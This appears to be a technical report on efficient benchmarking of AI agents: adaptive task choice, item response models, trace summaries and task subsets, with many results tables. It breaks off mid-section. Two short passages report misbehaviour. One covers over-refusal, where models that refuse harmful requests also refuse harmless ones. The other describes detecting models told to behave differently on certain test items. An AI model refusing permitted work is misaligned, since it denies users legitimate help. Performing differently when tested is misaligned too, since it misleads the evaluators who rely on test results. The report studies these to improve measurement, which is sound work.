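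The evaluator can stop once her estimate of the agent's ability is precise enough. The estimate's standard error is roughly one divided by the square root of the total Fisher information. To reach a standard error of 0.3, she needs a total of 11.1, which takes 45 tasks with an information of 0.25 each, 27 tasks with 0.42 each, or 12 tasks with discrimination a = 2 and difficulty exactly matching the agent's ability. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) stopped testing when the standard error fell below the average gap between neighbours on a leaderboard. For one language model, this took about 20 questions early in training and more than 80 midway through.

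A short test can correlate highly with the full benchmark and still measure each system imprecisely. Bulut replayed the recorded SWE-bench submissions and found that ability estimates from 25 adaptively chosen tasks correlated 0.98 with estimates from all 500. The replay used the Rasch model, in which a task provides at most 0.25 units of information, so 25 tasks leave a standard error of about 0.4. But the submissions solved between 0.4% and 79.2% of the tasks, and their abilities had a standard deviation of about 1.8. With systems this far apart, an error of 0.4 still allows a correlation of about 0.98, even though it can change a predicted score by up to ten percentage points.

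### How much comes from the model and how much from the choice of tasks

To separate the two, Johnson and Helm ran a comparison on 107 systems for SWE-bench Verified and 65 for Terminal-Bench 2.0. They treated each system in turn as new and fitted the item response model without it or any other system built on the same family of language models. On SWE-bench Verified, they chose tasks from a panel of 100 but predicted the official score on all 500. The table gives the average error in percentage points after 1, 5 and 20 rollouts.

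| Method | SWE-bench: 1 | 5 | 20 | Terminal-Bench: 1 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of successes, random tasks | 44.2 | 17.5 | 8.2 | 39.6 | 16.4 | 7.3 |
| Item response model, random tasks | 12.7 | 8.8 | 4.8 | 13.7 | 9.7 | 5.2 |
| Item response model, adaptive tasks | 8.0 | 6.2 | 3.4 | 11.2 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Traces only, random tasks | 8.1 | 6.9 | 6.0 | 12.7 | 10.7 | 9.3 |
| Item response model and traces, random tasks | 8.1 | 6.3 | 4.3 | 12.2 | 9.0 | 5.0 |
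| Item response model and traces, adaptive tasks | 6.2 | 4.8 | 3.4 | 9.9 | 5.9 | 3.7 |

With 20 tasks on SWE-bench Verified, about 70% of the improvement over a plain random sample came from the statistical model and the rest from adaptive choice. On Terminal-Bench, the model's share was about 60%. An evaluator can therefore run random tasks in parallel, without waiting for each outcome to choose the next task, and keep most of the benefit by applying the model to the results.

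Adaptive task selection still provides a useful further gain. With 20 rollouts, the model's average error is 4.8 points without adaptive selection and 3.4 with it. Assuming a 60% success rate, the formula for random samples gives about 59 tasks for a plain sample to match the first error and about 105 to match the second.

At very small budgets, the item response model does well mostly because it starts from a sensible guess and moves away from it slowly. Guessing that a new system will match the average score of earlier ones requires no rollouts and has an error of 13.9 points on SWE-bench Verified. That is more accurate than using the share of successes on five random tasks, and the item response model with one random task barely improves on it. The starting guess helps less when the new system is far better or worse than its predecessors.

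Hofmann and colleagues made the same three-way comparison on question-answering benchmarks, using item response models fitted to 102 earlier language models. They scored six models at 61 to 94 checkpoints during training and tested whether a model's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on another that tests the same kind of skill. With ten questions, the two ranks differed by an average of 20.0 places when models were ranked by their share of correct answers on random questions, 14.1 when ranked by the item response model on random questions, and 10.1 when ranked by the item response model on adaptively chosen questions. With 500 questions, the averages were 9.1, 8.4 and 8.3, so choosing questions adaptively made almost no difference.

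Adaptive choice still made scores steadier. With 500 random questions, scores fluctuated from one training checkpoint to the next about as much with the item response model as without it, and adaptive choice halved the fluctuation. It also avoided mislabelled questions, whose reference answers are wrong. On MMLU, a large exam-style benchmark, 100 random questions contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, and 100 adaptively chosen questions contained 0.01. Strong models fail a mislabelled question about as often as weak ones do, so its fitted discrimination is low and the adaptive rule rarely selects it. For the same reason, the rule should rarely select a repair task whose tests reject correct patches.

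Other statistical models can replace the item response model. In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) treat each question as an input variable and predict the full score with a form of regression that also takes account of pairs of questions. They choose the questions with an older rule called minimum redundancy maximum relevance, which divides the mutual information between a question and the full score by the question's average mutual information with those already chosen. For example, a question with 0.4 bits of information about the score and 0.2 bits of average overlap has a value of 2, so it ranks below one with 0.3 bits and 0.1 bits of overlap, which has a value of 3.

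The rule measures information about the score itself, as EPIG would, and penalises overlap, as BatchBALD does, but it doesn't need to estimate the new model's ability or wait for its results. With results from 30 or 50 earlier models, it predicted full scores more accurately than the item response methods Bowyer and colleagues compared it with, which used fixed sets of questions. It predicted poorly with very few earlier models. Replacing only the prediction step of two existing methods with this regression also improved them a lot, which again suggests that the statistical model matters at least as much as the choice of questions. Bowyer and colleagues tested language models on benchmark questions, not agents on long tasks, and did not include the adaptive loop.

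### What execution traces add

An outcome provides at most one bit of information, but a rollout also leaves a trace, which is the complete record of the agent's messages, commands and edits. Johnson and Helm compare two systems' traces for a SWE-bench task, which is to stop Django accepting usernames that end in a line break. Both systems made the same two-line correction. One wrote test scripts that crashed, then used a small script of its own instead and never ran Django's tests. The other ran the relevant test suite, and all 494 tests passed. This difference in method gives some evidence about how the two would do on harder tasks, but an outcome of 1 or 0 doesn't record it.

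Johnson and Helm first have a language model write a short checklist for each task, with six headings such as finding the relevant code, reproducing the bug and checking the fix. The model then summarises each trace under those headings, and a second program turns the summaries into lists of numbers. Systems with similar summaries on similar tasks sit close together on a map, and a regression predicts a new system's score from its position among the earlier ones.

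The summaries matter because a raw trace mostly reflects which system produced it. With one of the text encoders, a simple classifier could identify with 89% accuracy which of 107 systems had produced a raw trace. With the checklist summaries, this accuracy fell to 20%, while the accuracy for predicting whether the rollout had succeeded stayed about the same (82% and 84%).

Traces help most when very few tasks have been run. With one random task on SWE-bench Verified, estimates from traces had an error of 8.1 points, compared with 12.7 for the item response model. With 20 tasks, the item response model was more accurate, and adding traces to 20 adaptive outcomes made no difference. The gains on Terminal-Bench were smaller throughout. Johnson and Helm also tested how often each method identified the better of two systems whose true scores were at least five points apart. With one random SWE-bench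 task per system, traces and outcomes combined were right 88% of the time, the item response model 79% and plain outcomes 69%. With five tasks per system, all three exceeded 90%. Traces are therefore useful for screening many systems cheaply, but less useful for estimating a score accurately.

The researchers' cost comparison leaves out the cost of the language model that writes the summaries, which has to read every stored trace of every earlier system. One system's trace on the username task alone is almost 99,000 characters long. A provider also banned their account because it mistook the summarising for an attempt to copy a model's reasoning.

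*Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (Duan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses traces only from the earlier agents. A language model summarises each trace, and the summary adjusts the task's difficulty and discrimination for that agent while the item response model is trained. A second version of the model learns to make similar predictions without the summaries. The new agent then runs a fixed tenth of the benchmark, and the method needs only the outcomes of those runs.

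Averaged over four versions of SWE-bench, the error was 4.1 points, compared with 12.6 for the best competing item response method. But the comparison leaves out plain random sampling, which is a much stronger competitor. The last column below shows the error given by the formula for random samples at a success rate of 50%, where the error is largest.

| Benchmark | Agents with results | Tasks run | Error, Duan and colleagues | Expected error, random sample |
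|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | 35 | 30 | 4.5 points | 6.9 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | 70 | 50 | 4.3 points | 5.4 points |
| SWE-bench (full) | 14 | 229 | 4.8 points | 2.5 points |
| SWE-bench Pro | 14 | 73 | 2.9 points | 4.4 points |

On three of the benchmarks, the method probably beats choosing tasks at random by one to two and a half points. On the full SWE-bench, an evaluator would do better to draw 229 tasks at random and report the share solved. The surrogate adds more error than it removes there because it has only 14 agents to learn from and the evaluator is running so many rollouts.

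Duan and colleagues' method normally sorts tasks into bands of difficulty and picks the most informative ones within each band. When an ablation dropped the bands and took the most informative tasks overall, the average error rose from 4.1 to 17.6 points, but the rank correlation fell only from 0.97 to 0.94. They explain that the most informative tasks tend to be very hard and similar to each other. Such tasks can still put agents in the right order, but the surrogate has to estimate how each agent would do on all the others. Choosing tasks without the traces raised the error much less, to 5.4 points.

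### Where adaptive choice gained little

Two studies of safety benchmarks give a better idea of when adaptive choice fails, because they apply one method to many benchmarks. Most of the items are single prompts, such as a request for help with a crime, and the outcome is whether the model's reply was safe. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* fitted item response models to six benchmarks, holding out ten language models for each, and measured how well a few items reproduced the ranking of those ten on the full benchmark. The table gives the rank correlations at the smallest number of items where adaptive choice reached 0.90. For SafetyBench, the search ended before adaptive choice reached 0.90, so the table gives the correlations at the number of items where it ended.

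| Benchmark | Items | Language models | Items used | Adaptive | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 82 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| SimpleSafety | 100 | 77 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 77 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 29 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 77 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | 29 | over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

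The saving on AIR-Bench is very large in percentage terms but short-lived. With 38 items, adaptive choice reached 0.94 and random choice reached 0.93. The benchmark has only a few items that separate agents very sharply, and a random sample catches up once the adaptive rule has used them.

The researchers expected adaptive choice to work best where discrimination varies most between items. SafetyBench has nearly the highest variation of the six benchmarks, but adaptive choice did worst on it. A likely reason is that the researchers had only 19 language models left for fitting more than 11,000 items, so many items seemed to discriminate well only by chance.

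Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, measured how much luck can inflate estimates of discrimination. They split their language models into two halves, picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half, and refitted those items on the other. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the items kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination. When an item happens to divide the models perfectly, its estimated discrimination grows without limit unless the fit is constrained. Adding a prior that favours moderate values raised the share kept to 68%. An evaluator with a few dozen earlier agents should expect the same problem, and can run the same test on her own leaderboard before trusting a ranking of tasks by information.

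The main study covered up to 192 language models and eight benchmarks. It used the same prediction step for randomly and adaptively chosen items, so any difference is due to selection. With ten items, adaptive choice predicted full scores on three of the benchmarks with 18% to 34% less error than random choice. With 25 items the advantage shrank to between 4% and 21%, and with 50 items random choice did at least as well on five of the eight. HarmBench was one of the three benchmarks where adaptive choice helped, although the other study found no advantage on it. The two studies measured different things (scores and ranks) and used different models and different selections of HarmBench items, so the benchmark alone doesn't determine whether adaptive choice helps.

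Choosing each item only after seeing the previous outcome also added little in several of these cases. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* built a fixed set for AIR-Bench by repeatedly adding the item that most reduced the standard errors of the earlier models. This set reached 0.88 with six items, close to the 0.91 from adaptive selection, and 0.95 with 38.

### Whether one number can describe an agent

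These methods all assume that a system with a higher ability has a better chance on every task. Within one benchmark, this is often a fair approximation. Hofmann and colleagues tried models with two to five abilities on each of their benchmarks, and the fit did not consistently improve. Across benchmarks, the assumption can fail badly. When they fitted one ability to all six benchmarks together, the estimated ability of a language model called Amber rose during training, even though its answers on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, got worse. This happened because the fit gave most weight to the TruthfulQA questions that followed the general trend.

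Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found something similar for safety. A single factor explained 47% of the variation in models' abilities across the eight benchmarks, and three factors explained 77%. Abilities on HarmBench and on a test of needless refusals had a strong negative correlation because models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, a trade-off that a single safety score would hide.

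There is less evidence for agents. Ge and colleagues split ability into a model part and a scaffold part, but this still leaves one number per system. Bulut tested whether the two parts add up. Among 35 SWE-bench submissions where models and scaffolds overlapped enough to separate their effects, the language model accounted for 81% of the variation in ability, the scaffold for 14% and the particular pairing for 5%. The pairing effect is small but clearly present, and the other two shares are uncertain because the sample is small. Bulut's analysis doesn't test whether different agents are better at different kinds of task. The replay at Meta by She and Lin does, for questions about data analysis. With 200 questions, a statistical model with several abilities predicted scores more accurately than one with a single ability.

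Adaptive task selection can greatly increase the error caused by a wrong assumption about ability. Suppose a benchmark has 250 repair tasks and 250 website tasks, and every earlier system was about equally good at both, so a single ability score fits their results well. The repair tasks have a discrimination of 2, and the website tasks, which are noisier, have a discrimination of 1. At matching difficulty, a repair task then provides four times as much Fisher information, so the adaptive loop runs almost nothing else. If a new system solves 80% of the repair tasks but only 40% of the website tasks, its overall success rate is 60%, but the loop will estimate about 80%. More rollouts would shrink the standard error without correcting that estimate. A random sample would include both kinds of task and quickly reveal the difference between them.

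Psychologists check for this with person-fit statistics, which measure how improbable a set of outcomes is, given the estimated ability. A system that fails easy tasks and passes hard ones gets a poor fit. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used such a statistic to detect language models that they had told to be extra cautious on certain items when tested. It caught at least 80% of these cases while wrongly flagging 10% of ordinary models. But the check needs tasks whose predicted chance of success is well above or below 50%. If the chance is 50% for every task, all patterns of passes and failures are equally probable. An adaptive test tends to select tasks near 50%, especially under the Rasch model, so the evaluator has to add some that she expects to be easy or hard for the system.

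The evaluator can also require the loop to cover every type of task. On SafetyBench, with 68 items, a fixed set drawn equally from four levels of difficulty had a rank correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.70 for adaptive choice. On AIR-Bench, where the fitted discriminations were more reliable, the same precaution with six items lowered the correlation from 0.88 to 0.84. For agents, the natural groups are kinds of work, such as repairs and website tasks. A quota for each would have exposed the lopsided system in the example after a few rollouts, if the evaluator looked at each group's results separately before combining them into one ability estimate.

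## Simple task subsets and agents unlike the earlier ones

An evaluator can choose tasks without calculating information gain. She can set a quota for each kind of work, keep only tasks of medium difficulty, spread her rollouts over different kinds of task description, or draw tasks at random. Expected information gain is worth its extra complexity only if it beats these rules, including on new agent systems that may be stronger than all the earlier ones or use a scaffold nobody has tried.

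### Keeping tasks of middling difficulty

Ndzomga keeps only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved. This band comes from the item response model with equal discrimination, where a task's information is 0.25 at a pass rate of 50%, 0.21 at 30% or 70%, but 0.05 at 5%. The rule needs only each task's pass rate, and every new agent gets the same tasks, so the tasks can all run in parallel.

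The test data were earlier results on eight benchmarks. Seven came from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, with 13 to 38 agents each, and the eighth was Terminal-Bench 2.0, with 101 agents on 23 scaffolds. The rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks on every benchmark except SciCode. On the six of these with cost records, it would save about $447 of the $723 that a full evaluation of one agent typically costs.

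That figure assumes that middling tasks cost as much as the others, which may be too optimistic. In *Evaluating More with Less*, the 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks with pass rates closest to 50% cost $63 to run, compared with $45 for 100 random tasks. The agents in that study solved most of the benchmark, so a task that half of them failed was harder than average.

The table compares the rule with two others that chose the same number of tasks. It shows the rank correlation between the agents' order on the chosen tasks and their order on the full benchmark, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. The greedy rule repeatedly adds the task that most improves the prediction of earlier agents' scores. The last column is the standard deviation across random draws.

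| Benchmark | Tasks chosen | Middling | Greedy | Random | Spread of random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 39 of 89 | 0.980 | 0.988 | 0.980 | 0.003 |
| GAIA | 77 of 165 | 0.946 | 0.927 | 0.938 | 0.015 |
| SWE-bench Verified (reduced set) | 20 of 50 | 0.920 | 0.881 | 0.903 | 0.026 |
| USACO | 81 of 307 | 0.938 | 0.886 | 0.924 | 0.033 |
| TAU-bench Airline | 27 of 50 | 0.944 | 0.834 | 0.860 | 0.038 |
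| CORE-Bench Hard | 14 of 45 | 0.901 | 0.869 | 0.780 | 0.050 |
| Online Mind2Web | 86 of 300 | 0.921 | 0.612 | 0.808 | 0.062 |
| SciCode | 4 of 65 | 0.736 | 0.753 | 0.364 | 0.147 |

On the first four benchmarks, tasks of medium difficulty beat random ones by less than the spread between random draws. On the next three, the lead was about twice that spread. Ndzomga rejects random choice because its worst draw on Online Mind2Web had a correlation of only 0.54, but that was the worst of hundreds of draws, and an evaluator makes only one. The greedy rule did worse than random choice on five of the eight benchmarks. With results from only 22 agents on 300 tasks, as on Online Mind2Web, it will pick some tasks that predict the scores well only by chance.

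Most of the advantage of middling tasks seems to come from leaving out the hardest ones. Across all the tests, middling tasks had an average correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.89 for the easiest tasks, 0.82 for random ones and 0.64 for the hardest. On half of the benchmarks, the easiest and middling tasks were nearly the same set because most tasks were too hard for most agents.

All these correlations are somewhat inflated. The outcomes on the chosen tasks also count towards the full score, so a lucky pass raises an agent in both the subset ranking and the full ranking. A subset ranking from new rollouts on the same tasks would match the full ranking less closely.

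The rule fails on SciCode because only four of its 65 tasks fall in the band. With four tasks there are only five possible scores, so many of the 24 agents tie. If fewer than 10% of a benchmark's tasks fall in the band, Ndzomga advises widening it to 25–75% and then to 15–85%, but advises against using the rule at all on a benchmark as skewed as SciCode.

### Why the order survives when the scores do not

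Ndzomga ran five tests that differ in how the new agents relate to the old ones. Each test also used R² to measure how well a regression on the chosen tasks predicted the agents' full scores. R² is 1 minus the sum of the squared prediction errors divided by the sum of the squared distances of the true scores from their mean. It is 1 for perfect predictions and negative for predictions worse than guessing the mean for every agent.

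| New agents | Rank correlation, best rule | Rank correlation, average rule | R², best rule | R², average rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, same scaffold as the earlier ones | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| One agent, any scaffold | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| A random fifth of the agents | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| All agents on one scaffold | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Agents submitted later | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.52 |

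The "best rule" columns use the selection rule that did best on each benchmark, but an evaluator could not know in advance which rule that would be. The averages over all rules are lower but show the same pattern. Rank correlations stay within a narrow range, while R² falls substantially.

Suppose, for example, that three agents on a new scaffold have true scores of 35%, 45% and 55%, and that the regression, fitted to older scaffolds, predicts 45%, 55% and 65%. The predictions rank the agents correctly, but each is ten points too high, so R² is 1 − 300/200 = −0.5. On Online Mind2Web, R² went negative with a new scaffold while the rank correlation stayed above 0.90.

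More generally, Ndzomga writes an agent's full score as α times its score on the chosen tasks, plus a constant β, plus a remainder. A new scaffold can change α and β, making the predicted scores inaccurate. The agents' order stays the same as long as α is positive and the remainders are smaller than the gaps between agents. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar effect in random subsets. Models tend to pass and fail the same items, so a subset that happens to be easy raises all their scores together. This shared error doesn't average out over more models, but it doesn't change their order.

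The argument works only if every agent in the comparison has the same α and β. The middle agent in the example has a true score of 45% but a predicted score of 55%, so it would wrongly rank above an older agent whose true and predicted scores are both 50%. The evidence on new scaffolds is also thin. According to *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), each benchmark on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard compares one general-purpose scaffold with one specialised for that benchmark, so a test on a "new" scaffold there means going from one to the other.

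Rank correlation can also be high even when some close competitors are in the wrong order. In the new-scaffold test, even the best rules misordered one pair of agents in ten, and the average rule misordered about one in seven. Most of these pairs probably had similar scores, and they may be the pairs a buyer is trying to tell apart.

But the fall in R² exaggerates the effect of new agents. R² is lowest for a random fifth of the agents, which don't differ systematically from the rest. R² depends on how spread out the tested agents' scores are. A typical error of five points gives an R² of 0.89 if the scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, but only 0.49 if the standard deviation is seven points. A fifth of the 13 agents on USACO is only two or three, and their scores may easily be close together.

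### Agents stronger than any seen before

The mid-range rule drops the hardest tasks, including those on which a much stronger agent would stand out. Suppose a benchmark has 30 tasks that every earlier agent solved, 40 mid-range tasks and 30 that no earlier agent solved. Two new agents both solve all the easy tasks and 38 of the mid-range tasks, but one solves 5 of the hardest tasks and the other solves 25. Their full scores are 73% and 93%, yet the reduced benchmark gives both 95%. An item response model also assigns almost no information to a task that every earlier agent failed, so choosing tasks by expected information gain would miss the same difference.

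Ndzomga's test with later agents doesn't settle how serious this is. On Terminal-Bench, the test covered three and a half months, during which 51 agents joined the original 50, and the rank correlation for middling tasks was 0.975. But agents improved gradually over that period, and Ndzomga warns that a large jump in ability could make the chosen tasks obsolete much faster.

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested for such a jump directly. They compared eleven ways of predicting full scores on 19 benchmarks, most of them for language models rather than agents, with results from at least 84 models on each. In one test, the methods predicted the scores of new models that were a random quarter of the total. In the other, they learned from the weaker half of the models and predicted the scores of the top 30%. The table shows the average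 error in percentage points.

| Method | Similar models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share correct on random questions | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Regression on random questions | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Regression on the best of 10,000 random sets | 2.7 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| Item response model with clustering | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Corrected predictions (AIPW) | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

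For similar models, almost all of the gain came from the regression. Searching through 10,000 sets of questions for the best one lowered the error by only another 0.2 points. For stronger models, the regressions had about three times the error of a plain average, and quadrupling the number of questions barely helped. This kind of regression pulls its predictions towards the scores it was fitted to, which improves predictions for typical new models but worsens them for models that outperform all the earlier ones. Bowyer and colleagues found the same pull in their own method, which predicted scores too low for the best models and too high for the worst. They advise against using it on models far outside the earlier range.

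A model from an unfamiliar family is less of a problem than one stronger than all the earlier models. When Bowyer and colleagues held out whole families, their method's lead over the others shrank but mostly remained. Johnson and Helm also held out families and got encouraging results on SWE-bench Verified. But their data often included systems stronger than the one they were testing, so those results are little evidence of how well their method would work on a system that beats everything before it. Ge and colleagues, who predict an agent's ability from its language model and scaffold, state that their method cannot handle a model or scaffold that is missing from the earlier results.

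The last method in the table, augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW), uses predictions but checks them against a random sample. The estimate is

average prediction over all tasks + (success rate on the sample − average prediction on the sample).

Suppose an agent solves 60% of 50 random tasks. A statistical model predicted 50% for those tasks and 55% for the whole benchmark, which suggests that the sample was five points harder than average, so the estimate is 55 + (60 − 50) = 65%. If the model had underestimated the agent by another 20 points on every task, it would have predicted 30% and 35%, and the estimate would still be 35 + (60 − 30) = 65%. An error that is the same on every task cancels out, so the predictions help to the extent that they separate easy tasks from hard ones.

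With stronger models and 50 questions, AIPW beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, but the gain was small. AIPW's error was 4.0 points, while a plain average over 100 random questions had an error of 3.1. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no method beats a random sample twice as large. Their average errors support this for stronger models but not for similar ones, where regression on 50 questions had an error of 2.9 points and a plain average over 100 had 3.3.

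### Choosing tasks without any outcomes

A new benchmark has no earlier results, and evaluators may not trust old results after a jump in agents' ability. *Evaluating More with Less* compares fourteen strategies for choosing tasks that use only the tasks' content. The researchers replayed published outcomes from 12 to 101 agents on each of ten benchmarks.

One strategy, Category Partition, comes from software testing. It sorts tasks into categories by features such as the code repository, the length of the description and whether it contains an error trace, then takes one task from each category in turn until the budget runs out. Another, Adaptive Random, converts each task description into a vector and repeatedly adds the task least similar to those already chosen. A third has a language model rate each task from 1 to 4 on aspects such as how hard the fault is to locate and how large the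 change will be, then runs the tasks rated hardest.

The table shows each strategy's median error in the estimated success rate, in percentage points, after running 20% of the tasks. The last column is for choosing the tasks with historical pass rates closest to 50%, a version of the mid-range rule that does use earlier outcomes.

| Benchmark | Random | Category Partition | Adaptive Random | Judged hardest | Closest to 50% |
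|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 3.3 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 25.8 | 12.6 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 4.2 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 13.7 | 9.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 3.0 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 17.2 | 20.4 |
| USACO | 4.2 | 13.8 | 3.4 | 29.3 | 12.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.7 | 4.1 | 6.9 | 18.0 | 13.8 |
| TAU-bench Airline | 10.8 | 13.0 | 11.0 | 14.0 | 7.9 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 9.3 | 4.4 | 9.4 | 15.6 | 31.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (reduced set) | 10.6 | 9.0 | 8.3 | 25.0 | 21.5 |
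| GAIA | 5.9 | 4.7 | 6.2 | 13.1 | 5.0 |
| Online Mind2Web | 4.8 | 1.7 | 4.5 | 26.5 | 13.6 |

The paper's headline case is GPT 5.2 Codex on SWE-bench Verified. Category Partition selected 100 of the 500 tasks, which cut the cost from $225 to $47 and gave an estimate within 0.8 points of the true success rate of 72.8%. But 100 random tasks typically cost about $45, so the saving comes from running fewer tasks, not from how they were chosen. A random sample of that size has a standard error of 4.0 points, and about one in five would land within 0.8 points of the truth, so one good estimate for one agent is weak evidence that the strategy works.

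The full results are better evidence, though still not conclusive. Category Partition had a lower error than random choice on seven of the ten benchmarks, by a large margin on three, but on USACO its error was more than three times that of random choice. The researchers report a highly significant advantage over random choice, but their test treats 298 agent-benchmark pairs as independent. Category Partition picks one fixed set of tasks for each benchmark, and if that set happens to be representative, the estimates for all the agents improve together. The evidence is therefore closer to ten independent observations, and a strategy with no real advantage would beat random choice on seven or more of ten benchmarks at least one time in six.

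The results with larger budgets also suggest that Category Partition had some luck. When it ran half of SWE-bench Verified instead of a fifth, its median error rose from 1.8 to 2.8 points, while random choice's error fell to 1.6. The strategy divides this benchmark into 89 categories, 30 of them with a single task. The five largest categories hold 35% of the benchmark but receive at most ten of the first 100 rollouts, so a plain average gives far too much weight to rare kinds of task. Adaptive Random gained less than Category Partition on its best benchmarks, but it was never more than 0.3 points worse than random choice.

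Running the tasks judged hardest gives useless estimates of agents' success rates, but it finds more failures than random choice on all ten benchmarks. The gain is smaller where agents fail most tasks anyway. On CORE-Bench Hard, nine rollouts found eight failures, compared with seven for random choice. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the difficulty of all the tasks in SWE-bench Verified for about $8, and the much older GPT-4o mini gave a similar overall pattern for a few cents per benchmark.

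Part of the gain doesn't require a language model. On Online Mind2Web, running the tasks with the longest descriptions first found 41 failures in 48 rollouts, compared with 44 using a language model's ratings and 30 choosing tasks at random. This worked less well on SWE-bench Verified, where it found 34 failures in 100 rollouts, compared with 53 using the ratings and 27 choosing at random.

### Improving on a random draw

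If the main risk of a random draw is that its tasks may be too easy or too hard for every agent, the evaluator can draw several subsets and keep the most typical one, a method Ling, Zhong and colleagues call BestRand. To choose k tasks, they draw a pool of 4k tasks at random and run five earlier models on it. They then draw 128 random subsets of k tasks from the pool and keep the one on which the five models' scores are closest to their scores on the whole pool.

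On ten agent benchmarks, with 20% of the tasks, BestRand had an average error of 3.1 points. A single random draw had 3.7, and would need roughly a quarter more tasks to match BestRand. Two methods that use the same five models to pick representative tasks did slightly worse than random choice, with errors of 3.8 and 3.9 points. They also did worse than random choice when the new models were stronger, newer or from other families, while BestRand kept a small lead. But five models are very few, and methods that pick representative tasks improve when they have hundreds to learn from. This probably explains why Johnson and Helm, with about a hundred earlier systems, gained so much more from a fitted model.

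BestRand costs almost nothing if a leaderboard already holds the five models' outcomes. Otherwise, choosing 50 tasks requires running five agents on 200 tasks each. At $3.26 per rollout, this costs more than $3,000, twenty times the cost of running the chosen tasks once.

Simple methods also do well when the goal is to rank several agents. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Active Evaluation of General Agents*, had algorithms choose one task and two agents in each round, see both scores and update a ranking. One was Elo, the rating system from chess, which predicts that agent i beats agent j with probability

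1/(1 + 10^((θ_j − θ_i)/400)),

where θ is an agent's rating. A lead of 400 points means a 91% chance of winning. This is the curve of the item response model, with the opponent's rating in place of a task's difficulty. Elo chose both tasks and agents at random.

In simulations with eight agents and 50 tasks, Elo misordered an average of 0.6% of pairs of agents over 10,000 rounds, and ranking by plain average score misordered 0.2%. With score distributions taken from eight players of 57 Atari games, Elo misordered 1.1% and the plain average 26%. Elo ratings depend only on who won, so a huge margin in one game can't outweigh losses in others. Most agent benchmarks record only passes and failures, which have no margins, so a plain average is safer for them. A newer method that adjusts ratings to reduce the number of misordered pairs did best on the Atari data, at 0.8%.

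Choosing tasks carefully may still be worthwhile, although Lanctot and colleagues call Elo a consistently reliable choice. Few of the algorithms they tested chose tasks adaptively, and none used expected information gain. When agent rankings differed greatly between the simulated tasks, an algorithm that concentrated on a representative subset of tasks beat all the others. The experiments also assume that rollouts are cheap. Even in an easy simulation, the better algorithms took up to 2,000 rounds, or 4,000 rollouts, to identify and order the top three agents without error. Running all eight agents once on every task takes 400 rollouts.

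### Keeping a reduced benchmark up to date

An evaluator who still wants the savings of a fixed subset can guard against misjudging unfamiliar agents by refreshing the earlier results, adding random tasks, and running the full benchmark from time to time.

Ndzomga recommends starting with full runs of five to ten agents, or about fifteen if the choice of tasks needs to be stable. New agents then run only the tasks of medium difficulty. If the evaluator also wants to predict full scores, she refits the regression after every five to ten new agents. She occasionally does full runs to check whether the subset still ranks agents correctly, and chooses new tasks if the rank correlation falls below 0.75. That threshold is rather low, because if abilities follow a bell curve, more than a fifth of agent pairs are in the wrong order at 0.75.

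A few random tasks from outside the band would give an earlier warning. Suppose the evaluator adds three random tasks from the 30 in the example that no earlier agent had solved. The agent that can solve 25 of the 30 will almost certainly pass at least one of the three, and the agent that can solve five has a 43% chance of doing so. Even one pass is a good reason to run the whole benchmark. To correct the score as well, she needs a random sample of the whole benchmark, to which she can apply AIPW.

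Occasional full runs add little to the average cost. If a subset costs 40% of a full pass and every tenth agent runs the whole benchmark, the average cost per agent rises from 40% to 46% of a full pass. But a fixed schedule can miss the agent that matters most, so the evaluator should also run the whole benchmark on any agent that passes nearly all of the chosen tasks.

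## Choosing training tasks for a multi-agent system

So far, this report has covered measuring a finished agent system. In *Active Learning for Communication Structure Optimization in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Yang, Negrut and colleagues (2026) instead choose training tasks for tuning a multi-agent system, which they do by adjusting which agents may send messages to which. They then measure the tuned system on a separate, fixed set of questions.

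Tuning has much the same budget problem as evaluation. Every training step needs a rollout of the whole group of agents, so a developer who can afford 20 rollouts wants tasks that the tuning algorithm will learn from. Yang and colleagues rank candidate tasks by their approximate information gain about the links between agents.

### Links with adjustable probabilities

In the main experiments, six copies of GPT-4.1-nano, a small language model, work on each question. Each copy is an agent with its own role, such as mathematician, lawyer or critic. The agents answer one after another, and each sees the question and the messages from earlier agents that have a link to it. Another agent reads the whole exchange and gives the final answer.

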